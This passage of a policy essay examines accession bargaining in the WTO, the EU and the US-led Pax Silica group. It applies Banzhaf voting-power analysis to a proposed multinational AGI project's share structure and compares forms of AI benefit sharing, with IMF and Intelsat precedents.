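A country that wants to join the World Trade Organization (WTO) has to negotiate with the states that already belong. It explains its trade rules to a working party, which any member may join, and any member can also demand separate talks on tariffs and services. Any concession one member wins in those talks extends to all the others, because WTO members owe one another equal treatment. The treaty lets two-thirds of the members approve the final terms, but in practice they decide by consensus, so a single member can hold up an application. Georgia held up the application of Russia, which has more than thirty times its population, until Russia agreed in 2011 to international monitoring of trade through two breakaway Georgian regions.

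The applicant can ask for very little in return. It receives the market access that members already give one another, and no member has to cut a tariff to admit it.

China negotiated for 15 years before it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, and it accepted obligations that older members didn't have. For 12 years other members could restrict surges of Chinese goods under a looser test than the one they applied to each other. China also gave up export taxes on all but 84 products, although the WTO's general rules allow such taxes. When it taxed exports of rare earths, which electronics manufacturers need, the United States, the European Union and Japan won a case against it in 2014.

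Small Pacific island states have also faced hard bargaining to join the World Trade Organization. Tonga, with about 100,000 people, agreed to cap its tariffs at 20 percent, on terms that the charity Oxfam condemned as exceptionally harsh. Vanuatu backed away from a nearly finished deal in 2001 and joined only in 2012.

Krzysztof Pelc (2011), in *Why Do Some Countries Get Better WTO Accession Terms Than Others?*, found that members pressed hardest where their exporters had most to gain and went easier on the poorest applicants. Middle-income countries tended to make the largest concessions. A large market usually helps a country in trade talks, but it also gave members more reason to press an applicant for access.

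An AGI project might similarly ask little of a poor country with few resources, and a great deal of one with lithium, cheap electricity or many consumers. In the earlier bargaining example, a country with something to sell paid less for AI. That works only if the country can credibly threaten to withhold what it sells, which is difficult for a government that badly needs to join.

### Joining the European Union

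*National Interests, State Power, and EU Enlargement*, by Andrew Moravcsik and Milada Vachudova (2003), attributes the terms of the EU's eastern enlargement to "asymmetrical interdependence". The ten countries that joined in 2004 had a combined economy about 5 percent the size of the existing members' and needed the EU's market far more than the EU needed theirs. They could ask for adjustments but couldn't credibly threaten to stay out.

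Each country applying to join the EU had to adopt all existing EU law, some 80,000 pages, with only limited and mostly temporary exceptions. Much of that law came from bargains among earlier members. In 1970, for example, the six founders agreed on equal access to one another's fishing waters on the day membership talks opened with Britain, Denmark, Ireland and Norway, whose waters were much richer in fish. The applicants then had to accept the rule as part of existing law. Norwegians voted against joining in 1972, partly because of fishing.

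The old members also postponed some of the benefits of the 2004 enlargement. They could restrict workers from eight of the ten entrants for up to seven years, and Germany and Austria used the full period. Farmers in the new member states started on 25 percent of the EU's normal direct payments and didn't reach 100 percent until 2013. The entrants won some delays too. For example, Poland could limit purchases of farmland by other EU citizens for 12 years.

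### Did the entrants lose?

Most of the states that joined on poor terms did well. Poland's income per person, adjusted for prices, rose from about half of the EU average in 2004, when it joined, to almost four-fifths in 2024. China's exports of goods grew about sevenfold in the ten years after it joined the WTO, and its economy grew by about 10 percent a year.

Both countries might have grown quickly anyway, so comparisons with similar countries are more informative. *Institutional integration and economic growth in Europe* (Nauro Campos, Fabrizio Coricelli and Luigi Moretti, 2019) compares EU entrants with weighted combinations of non-members and estimates that joining raised income per person by about 10 percent on average within ten years, with Greece as an exception. *The value of making commitments externally* (Man-Keung Tang and Shang-Jin Wei, 2009) finds that economies ended up about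 20 percent larger after joining the WTO or its predecessor, but only if they had gone through a demanding entry process.

These studies compare entrants with countries that stayed outside, so they can't show that entrants did better than they would have without the club. A reluctant joiner would also outperform a similar country that had refused. But few people in eastern Europe wanted to keep the old status quo of communist rule and its aftermath. Poland looks much more like an eager joiner whose partners took advantage of its eagerness.

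Tang and Wei's result suggests that harsh terms can also benefit the country that accepts them. The WTO often demanded reforms that helped the entrant, for example by making imports cheaper and rules for investors more predictable, and outside pressure made those reforms harder to reverse. A promise not to train frontier AI might make everyone safer, including the country that gives it, but unlike the WTO reforms, it wouldn't make that country's industry more efficient.

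### Pax Silica

There is no AGI project to join, but since December 2025 governments have been deciding whether to join Pax Silica, the American-led group for AI supply chains. Its seven founding signatories were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories (Kertai 2026, *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*), and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity.

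India was not among the founders of Pax Silica. *India Signs the Pax Silica* (Bhandari 2026) describes concern within India that the country had missed a chance to help shape chip supply chains. The American ambassador announced an invitation in January, and India signed in February. The two months India spent outside were too short for its companies to have lost business, so if exclusion pushed India to join, it did so through fear of later losses. India also stood to gain from signing. The diffusion rule had put it in the middle group for chips, whereas Pax Silica offered partnership and has so far imposed no licensing requirement. Bhandari still expected India to keep hedging against dependence on the United States.

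The EU took longer. In March its governments failed to agree to let the European Commission negotiate. Agence Europe's *‘Pax Silica’ and semi-conductors* (2026) reports that France denied being the only obstacle and claimed that seven other members also wanted clarification and objected to Washington's refusal to negotiate. The EU likewise requires its own applicants to accept rules they can't change, although Washington's text was non-binding and far shorter than the EU's 80,000 pages of rules.

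The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* lists Greece, Finland and Sweden as EU members that signed individually, and says Italy was reportedly considering it. Each separate signature made a common refusal less useful. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that the lack of a cohesive chip policy reduces Europe's bargaining power, even though the Dutch company ASML controls a bottleneck in chipmaking machinery.

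A Commission official signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU on Tuesday 23 June, according to Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) cites secure supply chains and new business opportunities as reasons, and even presents signing as a contribution to the EU's technological sovereignty. The EU did protect some of its autonomy. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* says that participation does not affect the EU's export controls or foreign investment screening.

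The Commission signed the AI partnership in the middle of the June suspension, while its new partner was withholding the best AI from it. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the EU had negotiated for weeks before Anthropic offered it access to Mythos.

### What members undertake and what they get

The *Pax Silica Declaration* fits on two pages and consists mostly of shared beliefs and intentions. Signatories intend to strengthen investment security and to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against practices such as dumping. They also recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their policies on sensitive technology. Such cooperation could put more pressure on a country like the Netherlands to limit sales of chipmaking machines to China.

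The declaration encourages partnership on a list of technologies that includes frontier models. The signatories promise only that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the whole range of AI technology. The text doesn't define a trusted partner, guarantee any particular model or quantity, or provide a remedy for a country that loses service. Bhandari had urged the State Department in March to assure buyers that it would not arbitrarily withdraw American technology, but the declaration contains no such assurance.

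The June suspension was an early test of what membership was worth. Britain, Japan and Australia were founding signatories, but they lost access to Fable along with countries that had not signed. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* reports that a State Department representative, asked about this, said American technology dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive", and that the coalition was built on that understanding. Members had apparently agreed to help protect the technology without gaining a right to use it. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* argues that it is hard to export a full set of American AI products while denying foreigners the most advanced models.

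On 15 November a smaller group, made up of the seven founders, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. According to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), it sets out a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and calls for stronger enforcement of the national rules that protect them. It proposes five working groups, on subjects from AI adoption to supply-chain security. The signatories stress the importance of "mutually beneficial access" to emerging technologies, which is well short of a right to a frontier model. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the declaration does not specify how governments will carry out their commitments or how much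 American money will support them.

India was left out entirely in December 2025 but was in the inner group eleven months later, so joining late has not left it with a lower rank. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission may follow, according to media reports cited in the Deccan Chronicle's *India Joins US-Led Pact on AI Supply Chains* (2026). China is the obvious outsider, and its state newspaper Science and Technology Daily calls the group an "exclusive small circle" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026).

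So far Pax Silica is a weak case of Gruber's mechanism, because members have given up little and non-members such as Canada can still buy American AI. Countries may have joined quickly simply because membership required little of them. Members can also refuse American requests after joining. In May a Philippine official said that the United States had asked for a planned industrial zone to operate under American law, and that his government had refused. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, denied having sought diplomatic immunity there and said he wanted legal certainty for investors.

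States could come to lose more by staying outside. Al Manassa, an Egyptian news site, relays a Reuters report that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 countries that signed the AI opportunity statement. In the draft, the department warned that joining China's rival AI organisation could affect their place in Pax Silica. It had not sent the letter at the time of the report. If it did, a country such as Kazakhstan, which belongs to both groups, might have to choose between them.

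For now, the Chinese alternative limits how harsh Washington's terms can be. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), former Commerce Department adviser Saif Khan predicts that much of the world will lean towards Chinese open-weight models, at least on the margin. A country that can download a good model for free is closer to the refuser in the table, whose position outside the club is worth 90.

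### When the club controls the trade

A single AGI project would aim to remove that alternative, and under Forethought's draft it would also exclude states that broke its conditions from all AI-related trade. This could cover most trade if companies used AI to make most goods. (Project members in the WTO would probably have to invoke its national security exception.) The ban would make staying outside worse, so the project could offer poor terms and still get states to join.

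Baldwin's domino effect would work faster here than it did in Europe. A Norwegian exporter outside the single market could still sell there, on somewhat worse terms. A state under the project's trade ban could sell nothing to the project's members, or later to any other country that agreed to enforce the ban. The last few states to refuse would have almost no one left to trade with. Most governments would be accepting good standing without a vote rather than membership, but they would face the same pressure. Even if every state accepted, that would therefore be poor evidence that the project's benefits had made up for the loss of power.

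Supporters of a project could object that Gruber's baseline, the old status quo, is unfair because it is disappearing anyway. Even a bad treaty might be better than an American monopoly, which is the baseline Forethought uses for its draft. But that doesn't justify the trade ban, because the members would be choosing to impose that penalty. They could defend it as a way to stop dangerous training, but that defence would not cover a state that trained nothing dangerous and merely objected to the terms.

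Joining would be closer to a free choice if a country could refuse and keep roughly what it has now. When Norwegians voted against joining the EU in 1994, they kept access to the single market through a separate agreement, though they had to adopt many of its rules. Vanuatu could stay out of the WTO for a decade because its neighbours and tourists kept coming. A country should also be able to change its mind later. Britain lost something by leaving the EU after 47 years, but it still had a working civil service. A country that had rebuilt its administration around the project's AI might be unable to run its government if it left, even if it had joined freely.

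## How much say junior members have

A state that joined the project as a full member would get votes as well as AI. Under Forethought's draft, votes come with shares, as in a company, and the United States would own 52 percent of the shares. A junior member is one whose votes can't decide ordinary questions. By that definition, Britain, Japan and Germany would be junior members, along with every country that bought shares later. They might still influence some decisions, but a member's share of the votes is a poor guide to how much influence it would have.

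### Votes and voting power

Voting power is how often a member's vote can change the result. The usual measure is the Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf published in 1965. It is based on every combination of members that could win a vote. A member is critical to a winning combination if the others would lose without it. Each member's voting power is the number of combinations to which it is critical, as a share of the total of these numbers for all members.

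Suppose A has 52 votes, B has 33 and C has 15.

| Members in favour | Votes | Simple majority | Two-thirds majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 52 | Wins | Loses |
| B alone | 33 | Loses | Loses |
| C alone | 15 | Loses | Loses |
| A and B | 85 | Wins | Wins |
| A and C | 67 | Wins | Wins |
| B and C | 48 | Loses | Loses |
| All three | 100 | Wins | Wins |

Under simple majority rule, A belongs to all four winning combinations and is critical to each. B and C are never critical, so A has all the voting power. If A had 49 votes and C had 18, any two members could outvote the third, and each member would have a third of the power. Moving three votes from C to A therefore makes B powerless too, even though B keeps its 33 votes.

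Under a two-thirds rule, A is critical in three winning coalitions, and B and C in one each. This gives A 60 percent of the voting power and the others 20 percent each. A can veto any proposal but needs B or C to pass one, and C's vote is as useful to A as B's.

A member can be powerless even when no other member has a majority. In 1964 the governing board of Nassau County, New York, had 115 votes and needed 58 to pass a measure. The three largest members had 31, 31 and 28 votes, so any two of them could pass a measure together. North Hempstead had 21 votes, but they could never change the result.

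The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, although real governments tend to vote with their friends and against their rivals. It measures only what the rules allow, so it is most informative when a member scores zero, which means that member's vote can never change the outcome, however the others vote.

### What the US could decide alone

The eight other founders in Forethought's draft would hold 15 percent of the shares between them. States in good standing would hold 10 percent, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 percent. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the US could pass them even if every other government voted against them.

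Major decisions need a two-thirds majority. Under the treaty text, these include the choice of company to build AGI, limits on the values the AI is trained to follow, the deployment of models, the release of weights and amendments to the treaty. The list omits changes to the training threshold, approval of a member's own training run above it, and the price of API access. Unless the governors treated these as major too, the US could lower the threshold and refuse a South Korean company permission to train, even if all eight US partners were opposed.

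Deciding whether a non-member is in good standing is also a major decision. Whether this protects the non-member depends on what happens when a vote fails, which the draft doesn't specify. If a country keeps its standing until two-thirds vote to remove it, friendly members might be able to block the removal. If it needs two-thirds to gain good standing, or to recover it after a dispute, the US can deny it that standing by voting no.

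### A clause that the treaty text leaves out

Everyone except the US would together have at most 48 percent of the votes, so the US could veto every major decision. It is much less clear whether anyone else could block one.

If governments bought the whole 23 percent and every share carried a vote, the US and the other founders would have 67 percent of the votes, just over two-thirds, and could outvote the buyers and the states in good standing combined. The US could also act without the other founders if the buyers supported it, since together they would have 75 percent.

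Company shares carry no votes, however. If companies bought the entire 23 percent, only 77 percent of shares would vote, and the US's 52 percent would give it 67.5 percent of the vote, enough to make major decisions alone. This could also happen at the start, because the project would sell the 23 percent in stages and unsold shares presumably wouldn't vote. The draft is also unclear on whether the 10 percent for states in good standing carries votes. If that 10 percent doesn't, the US would pass two-thirds of the vote once companies held 12 of the 23 percent.

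The plan's summary guards against this by also requiring two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to major decisions. Four founders could therefore block a major decision, however many shares the US could muster. The treaty text omits this test, perhaps by oversight, and mentions only the two-thirds vote share.

The Banzhaf index shows how much depends on the omission. Take the project's first day, before anyone else has bought in.

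| Rule for major decisions | US voting power | Each other founder | The eight together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of votes (treaty text) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Two-thirds of votes and six of nine founders (summary) | 25% | 9.4% | 75% |

In the second row, a winning combination is the US plus at least five of the eight partners. There are 93 such combinations, and the US is critical to all of them. Each partner is critical only in the 35 where exactly four of the other seven have agreed, so New Zealand would have the same power as Japan.

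The 75 percent figure exaggerates the partners' position. Nothing could pass without the US, and eight governments that rely on it for defence would not vote at random. Being able to block a decision also helps only if the project needs that decision before it can act. Deploying a model requires a major vote, but the draft doesn't define deployment, and the US might argue that running a model inside the project to speed up AI research doesn't count. Still, a government negotiating to become a founder should probably care more about getting this clause into the treaty than about raising its share from 2 percent to 3 percent.

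Countries outside the nine would gain little directly from the clause. States in good standing would share 10 percent of the project, with half divided equally and half by population. If nearly every country qualified, Ethiopia would own about 0.1 percent of the project, too little to have a governor.

### Sixteen percent and a veto

Ethiopia already has a share of that size in the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that are running out of foreign currency. Each IMF member gets some basic votes, plus one vote for every 100,000 SDRs (the IMF's unit of account) of its quota, or financial subscription. Ethiopia's quota of 300.7 million SDRs gives it 3,007 votes, and basic votes raise the total to 4,459. That is 0.09 percent of all votes (Yaregal, 2026, *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*).

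The United States has 17.46 percent of the IMF's quotas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*, and about 16.5 percent of the votes. It can lose an ordinary vote, but changing quotas or amending the IMF's founding articles takes 85 percent of the votes, so the US is the only country that can block either by itself. The World Bank has a similar rule for amending its charter. Its members raised the requirement from 80 to 85 percent in 1989, when the American share was falling below 20 percent, which preserved the American veto.

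Dennis Leech (2002), in *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund*, calculated Banzhaf indices for the IMF's members in 1999. The US had considerably more power over ordinary decisions than its 17 percent of the votes suggested, because the remaining votes were scattered among many countries. It had little more than a veto over decisions needing 85 percent, and many other groups could also block those. Leech recommended that the IMF abolish special majorities. That makes sense for an organisation whose largest member has a sixth of the votes, but in a project whose largest member has 52 percent, the other members could influence only the decisions that required a special majority.

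Most IMF members also share a representative. The executive board has 25 seats, and a director who represents several countries casts all their votes as a block. Canada shares a director with Ireland, Jamaica and several other Caribbean countries, and has about two-thirds of the group's votes. Jamaica is therefore in the same position as C in the first table, both inside its group and on the board.

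### Fifteen years of voice reform

Members of the IMF and the World Bank have agreed for years that voting shares should follow changes in the world economy. In December 2010 the IMF's members approved a reform that would move about 6 percent of the quotas to emerging and under-represented economies and lift China's share from 4 to 6.4 percent. They hoped to complete it by October 2012, but the US Congress didn't approve it until December 2015, and it took effect the next month. The old shares stayed in force in the meantime, so the delay did little harm to the United States.

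In 2010 the World Bank announced a reform that it said would give developing and transition countries 47 percent of the votes. Jakob Vestergaard and Robert Wade (2013) pointed out in *Protecting Power* that this group included several high-income countries. Without them, the share of low- and middle-income countries had risen only from about 35 to about 38 percent, and rich countries still had over 60 percent. A junior member told of a large shift in votes would do well to check which countries are counted as gaining.

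In 2023 the IMF's members avoided changing anyone's share by raising every quota by 50 percent. The Bretton Woods Project (2023), a British group that monitors the IMF and World Bank, reports that the US had made any realignment of shares conditional on China "respecting the roles and norms of the IMF". The US got the version it preferred but then didn't ratify it. The increase needs the consent of members with 85 percent of the quotas, and the IMF kept extending the deadline, most recently to 15 November 2026. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was still working to obtain congressional approval a month before that date.

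The next review is supposed to deal with realignment. Members had promised to develop possible approaches by June 2025, but later promised principles by spring 2026 instead (Bretton Woods Project, 2025). The IMF (2026) published these in April as the Diriyah Guiding Principles, which fill about a page. They call for quota shares that better reflect members' positions in the world economy and protect the poorest, while avoiding "excessive change" for any member in a single review. They contain no new formula, target or timetable. In October, China's central bank governor asked for a formula and a timetable (TMTPost, *中国人民银行行长潘功胜出席第54届国际货币与金融委员会会议*). Bessent also wants a new formula before any realignment, so the two largest economies agree that one is needed but could still disagree about what goes into it.

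A bill before Congress would add another obstacle. According to congress.wiki's *Exchange Rate Accountability Act of 2026* (2026), it would require the US to oppose a quota increase for any of the ten largest shareholders that failed tests on its currency policy and reporting, unless the president waived the rule. The bill has not advanced since it was introduced in April.

Progress is slower still at the World Bank. A United Nations conference in Seville in 2025 only encouraged the Bank's governors to review the shareholdings, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Strained multilateralism* (2026). Before the conference, 134 developing countries had asked for basic votes to rise from 5.5 percent of the total to 11 percent, roughly their level when the IMF began. If the countries had got everything they asked for, Ethiopia's share of IMF votes would have risen from 0.09 to about 0.11 percent.

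Even the top jobs follow an old understanding that a European runs the IMF and an American the World Bank. THISDAY's *How Quiet Reform May Reshape IMF’s Leadership Selection Process* (2026) reports that analysts saw a breakthrough in the Diriyah principles, which call for open, merit-based selection. The G20 group of large economies made a similar call in 2009. Since then, the IMF has chosen two more Europeans and the World Bank three more Americans.

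### Influence beyond the votes

IMF loans need only a simple majority, so under the voting rules the US would need many allies to direct a loan to a friendly country. Several studies suggest that the US still influences who gets loans. Strom Thacker's *The High Politics of IMF Lending* (1999) found that developing countries were more likely to get an IMF loan if their votes at the United Nations had moved closer to the American position.

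Such countries might also have changed their economic policies in ways the IMF liked. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland largely avoided this problem by studying temporary seats on the UN Security Council, which many countries obtain through regional rotation or elections that have little to do with their finances. In *Global Horse Trading* (2009) they found that countries were more likely to be under an IMF programme while holding a seat, and in *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015) that seat-holders' loans came with about 30 percent fewer conditions. France, Britain and Japan may also want Security Council votes, so the US may not have arranged all of this alone.

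Randall Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011) argues that in ordinary times, the IMF's staff and board follow the formal rules and smaller members get a reasonable hearing. When the US cares enough about a case, it intervenes informally, and the other members tolerate this because they want the US to stay in the organisation. Ethiopia may therefore get normal treatment for years, until a dispute that matters to the US shows how little say it has.

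An AGI project would give its leading member more ways to do this. The US would have the formal majority it lacks at the IMF, half the computing power would be on its territory, and the company building the AI would probably be American. The US could favour a friendly government by giving it faster API access or earlier access to new models, without asking the board.

### Where smaller members have been heard

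The IMF's board seldom takes a formal vote. Its rules require the chair to look for the sense of the meeting, so directors argue until most of them can accept a decision, and a well-prepared director from a small group can change it. This gives small members an advantage they would not have if shares were simply counted. But directors know how many votes each speaker has, and one who would lose a vote has good reason not to ask for one. It is rarely clear from the minutes whether the large members compromised to reach consensus or the small ones may have given up.

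Developing countries have also used the 85 percent rule to get a better offer. In 1994 the leading rich countries proposed that the IMF create 16 billion SDRs, which members can exchange for hard currency. Developing countries wanted 36 billion. Together they had more than 15 percent of the votes, and at a meeting in Madrid they refused the smaller amount. Members settled on about 21 billion in 1997. However, the compromise required an amendment to the IMF's articles, and the US held it up for twelve years by not accepting the amendment until 2009.

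Junior members have made some gains without confrontation. In 2024, the IMF added a third board seat for sub-Saharan Africa (Bretton Woods Project, 2024). The seat gave the region another representative in board discussions but no additional votes.

Competition has probably helped more. While Congress delayed approving the 2010 IMF reform, China set up the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), and Britain, Germany and France joined in 2015 against American wishes. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa founded the New Development Bank with equal votes. Supporters of the IMF reform argued that American delay was driving countries towards such rivals, and Congress approved it weeks before the AIIB opened. The timing suggests that competition played a part, but Congress conceded only what the US had already agreed to five years earlier. The AIIB also copied the American model rather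 closely. China has about 26 percent of the votes, so it can block the most important decisions, which require 75 percent.

Dissatisfied members of an AGI project couldn't found a competitor in this way without breaking the ban on frontier training.

### The original Intelsat

Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which Forethought modelled its plan, is the best evidence that a dominant founder can give up some of its control. Votes depended on expected telephone traffic, and in 1964 the US had 60.1 percent of them. New members could dilute this share, but they could receive no more than 17 percent in total, so the US could never fall below 50.5 percent. COMSAT, an American company that Congress had created for the purpose, managed the system.

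Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5 percent, so the US had to win over at least some Europeans. For decisions on budgets, contracts, launches and the satellites, the 12.5 percent requirement fell to 8.5 percent if members hadn't agreed after 60 days.

This clause changed the balance of power considerably. If the Europeans voted as one block and Canada, Japan and Australia as another, the Banzhaf index gives the US and Europe half the power each under the first rule, and the other block none. After 60 days, the US has 60 percent and each block has 20 percent. Europe could delay a launch contract for two months but couldn't stop it if the other block sided with the US. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously, according to Forethought.

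Intelsat's rule was also safer for junior members than a two-thirds majority, because it counted only non-American votes. The US would never have been able to meet it alone, even if shares had been sold to companies that couldn't vote. An AGI treaty could include the same kind of rule in one sentence.

In 1964 the Europeans considered threatening to build their own system, but they lacked the technology, so they negotiated together and accepted poor interim terms. Both sides expected the promised renegotiation to go better for Europe as the American lead shrank. The talks began in 1969, and Japan and Australia proposed the compromise that became the basis of the final text. From 1973 the final text capped the American vote at 40 percent, however much the US used the satellites. COMSAT stopped managing the system after a transition that lasted until 1979, and members could set up regional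 systems under an agreed procedure.

The US thus lost substantial formal power even though it still had the best satellites. Intelsat needed other governments to build or permit ground stations, and the US wanted their goodwill in the Cold War. An AGI project would need Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment, at least until it had enough chips, so its junior founders might start with more leverage than the Europeans had in 1964, but they might have less by the time of the new talks.

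The US had been willing to wait because it cared most about the early decisions, especially the type of satellite. It wanted high-orbit satellites that could also serve poor countries, and it got them while it still had its majority. Members could revisit that choice whenever they ordered the next generation. But if an AGI project decided in its first years whose instructions its AI would obey, a larger vote in 2045 might come too late to change that decision.

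## Sharing AI's outputs, the systems themselves, or control over them

Most states would have no vote in a single AGI project, or too small a vote to matter, so they would depend on what its members chose to share. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to the gains from AI. A leading state or company could share the resources for developing AI, such as compute, data and skilled engineers. It could also share access to the finished systems, or the money made from them.

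A poor country that receives AI might want faster growth, or the ability to build and regulate AI for itself, while the country that shares it may want diplomatic support and customers for its companies. Cheap API access under an exclusive contract would help the recipient's economy and give the supplier influence, but make the recipient less independent.

Dennis and colleagues expect five problems with sharing. It may be redundant, because markets would have spread AI anyway. It may be politically impossible, given that in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid. It may give more people access to dangerous capabilities. Leading states may refuse to share whatever matters most strategically. And a powerful state may use sharing to coerce the recipient.

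A leading state could coerce others by blocking trade in a technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offering to relax the block in return for concessions. It could also share AI on good terms, then threaten to withdraw it once the recipient depended on it. Forethought's draft partly resembles the first approach, although its purpose is safety. Non-members could no longer buy frontier chips, so part of what they got through the API would only replace something they can buy today.

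### Six things a project could share

API access and a copy of the weights leave a country in very different positions, so the table divides the options more finely and lists them roughly in order of how much control the recipient gains. It also includes decision rights, because Dennis and colleagues suggest "sharing governance" as a further form of benefit sharing.

| Form of sharing | What the recipient gets | Who can withdraw it, and how fast | Dependence that remains | Added misuse risk |
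|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished products | Medicines, vaccines, better crops | Nobody, after delivery; the project can stop later shipments | On new supplies, unless the recipient can make its own | Very low |
| Money | Cash to spend on anything | Nobody, after payment; the project can stop the next payment | On future payments, if the budget relies on them | Low |
| API access | Use of the project's models | The project or its host government, within hours | Almost total for services that run on the model | Moderate, since the supplier can monitor and block users |
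| Weights run locally | A working model that the recipient can adapt | Nobody, if the recipient controls the copy; the project can withhold the next version | On chips and newer models | High, since users can remove safeguards and thieves can steal copies |
| Capacity to train | Chips, engineers, data and methods | Cloud providers, within hours; chip suppliers can refuse replacements over years | On the chip supply chain and the project's permission | Highest, since the recipient can create new capabilities |
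| Decision rights | Votes or vetoes on releases, prices and good standing | Other members, slowly by amending the treaty or quickly by ignoring it | On the project following its own rules | Depends on what the voters approve |

API access gives a country more control than a shipment of medicine does, but it is much easier to withdraw. Nobody can take back a vaccine once it has been given, whereas customers lost access to Fable 5 within hours of the American order of June 2026. When the service returned, Anthropic had added a stricter filter against hacking, which blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. A customer that held the weights could have kept the old version.

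A supplier can also weaken access without ending it. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the United States could offer models one to three generations old, models for a single purpose such as healthcare, or slower and more closely monitored service. A treaty that promised only "API access" would allow all of these. The essay distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power much as it was, from power-sharing, which changes it. According to the essay, the line is blurry because a very large payment that nobody could cancel would also make the recipient more powerful.

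A supplier has much more leverage if it can take a gift back. In the earlier bargaining example, a country with free access worth 200 would lose 130 in a cutoff. If the project also gave the country a permanent copy of an older model worth 150, the country would lose only 50.

Training capacity is the most expensive thing to share. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) says that training a large language model can cost $300–400 million. It recommends shared computing centres that are explicitly required to serve developing countries, and software that users can move elsewhere. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes a secure multilateral mechanism for sharing algorithms, computing power and data, so that latecomers can leapfrog. But chips are of little use without engineers, and engineers often leave the countries that train them. Dennis and colleagues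 cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. Forethought's training threshold would also limit what countries could do with shared capacity.

Few states have decision rights even without a monopoly. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN count of which countries had joined seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Only the G7 countries had joined all seven, and 118 countries had joined none.

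### What a tenth of the equity would pay

The value of the 10 percent reserved for states in good standing depends on how many states qualify and how much the project earns. Suppose the nine founders take none of it, the other 184 members of the United Nations, with 7.5 billion people, all qualify, and the project pays out $1 trillion in profit a year, more than any company has ever earned. The reserved share would then be $100 billion a year. The half split equally would give each country about $272 million, and the half split by population would give it about $6.67 per inhabitant.

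| | Population | Share of the project | Yearly payment | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonga | 100,000 | 0.027% | $272 million | $2,724 |
| Ethiopia | 135 million | 0.117% | $1.17 billion | $8.68 |
| India | 1.46 billion | 1.00% | $10.0 billion | $6.85 |

Tonga would receive roughly half of what its economy now produces in a year, and India about a quarter of 1 percent of its own annual output. These amounts would rise in proportion to the project's earnings. Under the draft, a country must account for more than 1 percent of investment to have a governor. India would not qualify because it would have invested nothing, although its share of the payments would be almost exactly 1 percent.

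The recipients would also pay some of this money themselves, as customers. Suppose that countries buy AI in proportion to the size of their economies and that it costs little to run. India produces about 3.5 percent of the world's output, so it would pay the project about $35 billion and get $10 billion back. Ethiopia, with about 0.1 percent, would pay about $1 billion and get back slightly more. A price cut of 30 percent would be worth more to India than its shares.

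The draft doesn't specify what happens to the shares of a state that loses its good standing. If the other states divided them, India would gain about $2.2 billion a year from China's exclusion. That would give India a reason not to object to an unfair decision.

### Promised profits and purchased shares

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise to donate part of any enormous future profits. They would make the promise while such profits were still unlikely, so that it would cost them little. The share donated would rise with the company's profit relative to gross world product, the world economy's total output. A company would owe nothing on profit up to 0.1 percent of gross world product, 1 percent of the portion between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent of the portion between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that.

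In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in profit when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, $24.12 billion on the next $2.412 trillion and $464 billion on the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total, $488.12 billion, is just under 10 percent of its profit, close to the share in Forethought's draft. But the clause requires a much smaller share at lower profits. A company that earned $1 trillion in a world economy of $120 trillion would owe $8.8 billion, whereas the draft would set aside $100 billion.

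The clause doesn't require a country to be in good standing, so it could help people whose government had fallen out with the project, but it wouldn't give any country ownership of anything. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who would distribute the money, and worry that companies would avoid paying through loopholes or creative accounting. They accept that taxes might be better overall, but say a tax would mostly benefit the country that collected it. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, likewise notes that countries with the chips can set the tax rates while others are left behind.

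*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) describes a more ambitious version, a "Windfall Trust" that would belong to everyone alive. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents profit sharing partly as compensation, because generative AI draws value from data that people have produced over centuries.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more companies build AGI and sell shares to governments, pension funds and individuals around the world, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent for any one country. The model relies on existing property law, which Bostrom trusts more than a new institution. Wide ownership would also give influential people in many countries a reason to oppose a government takeover.

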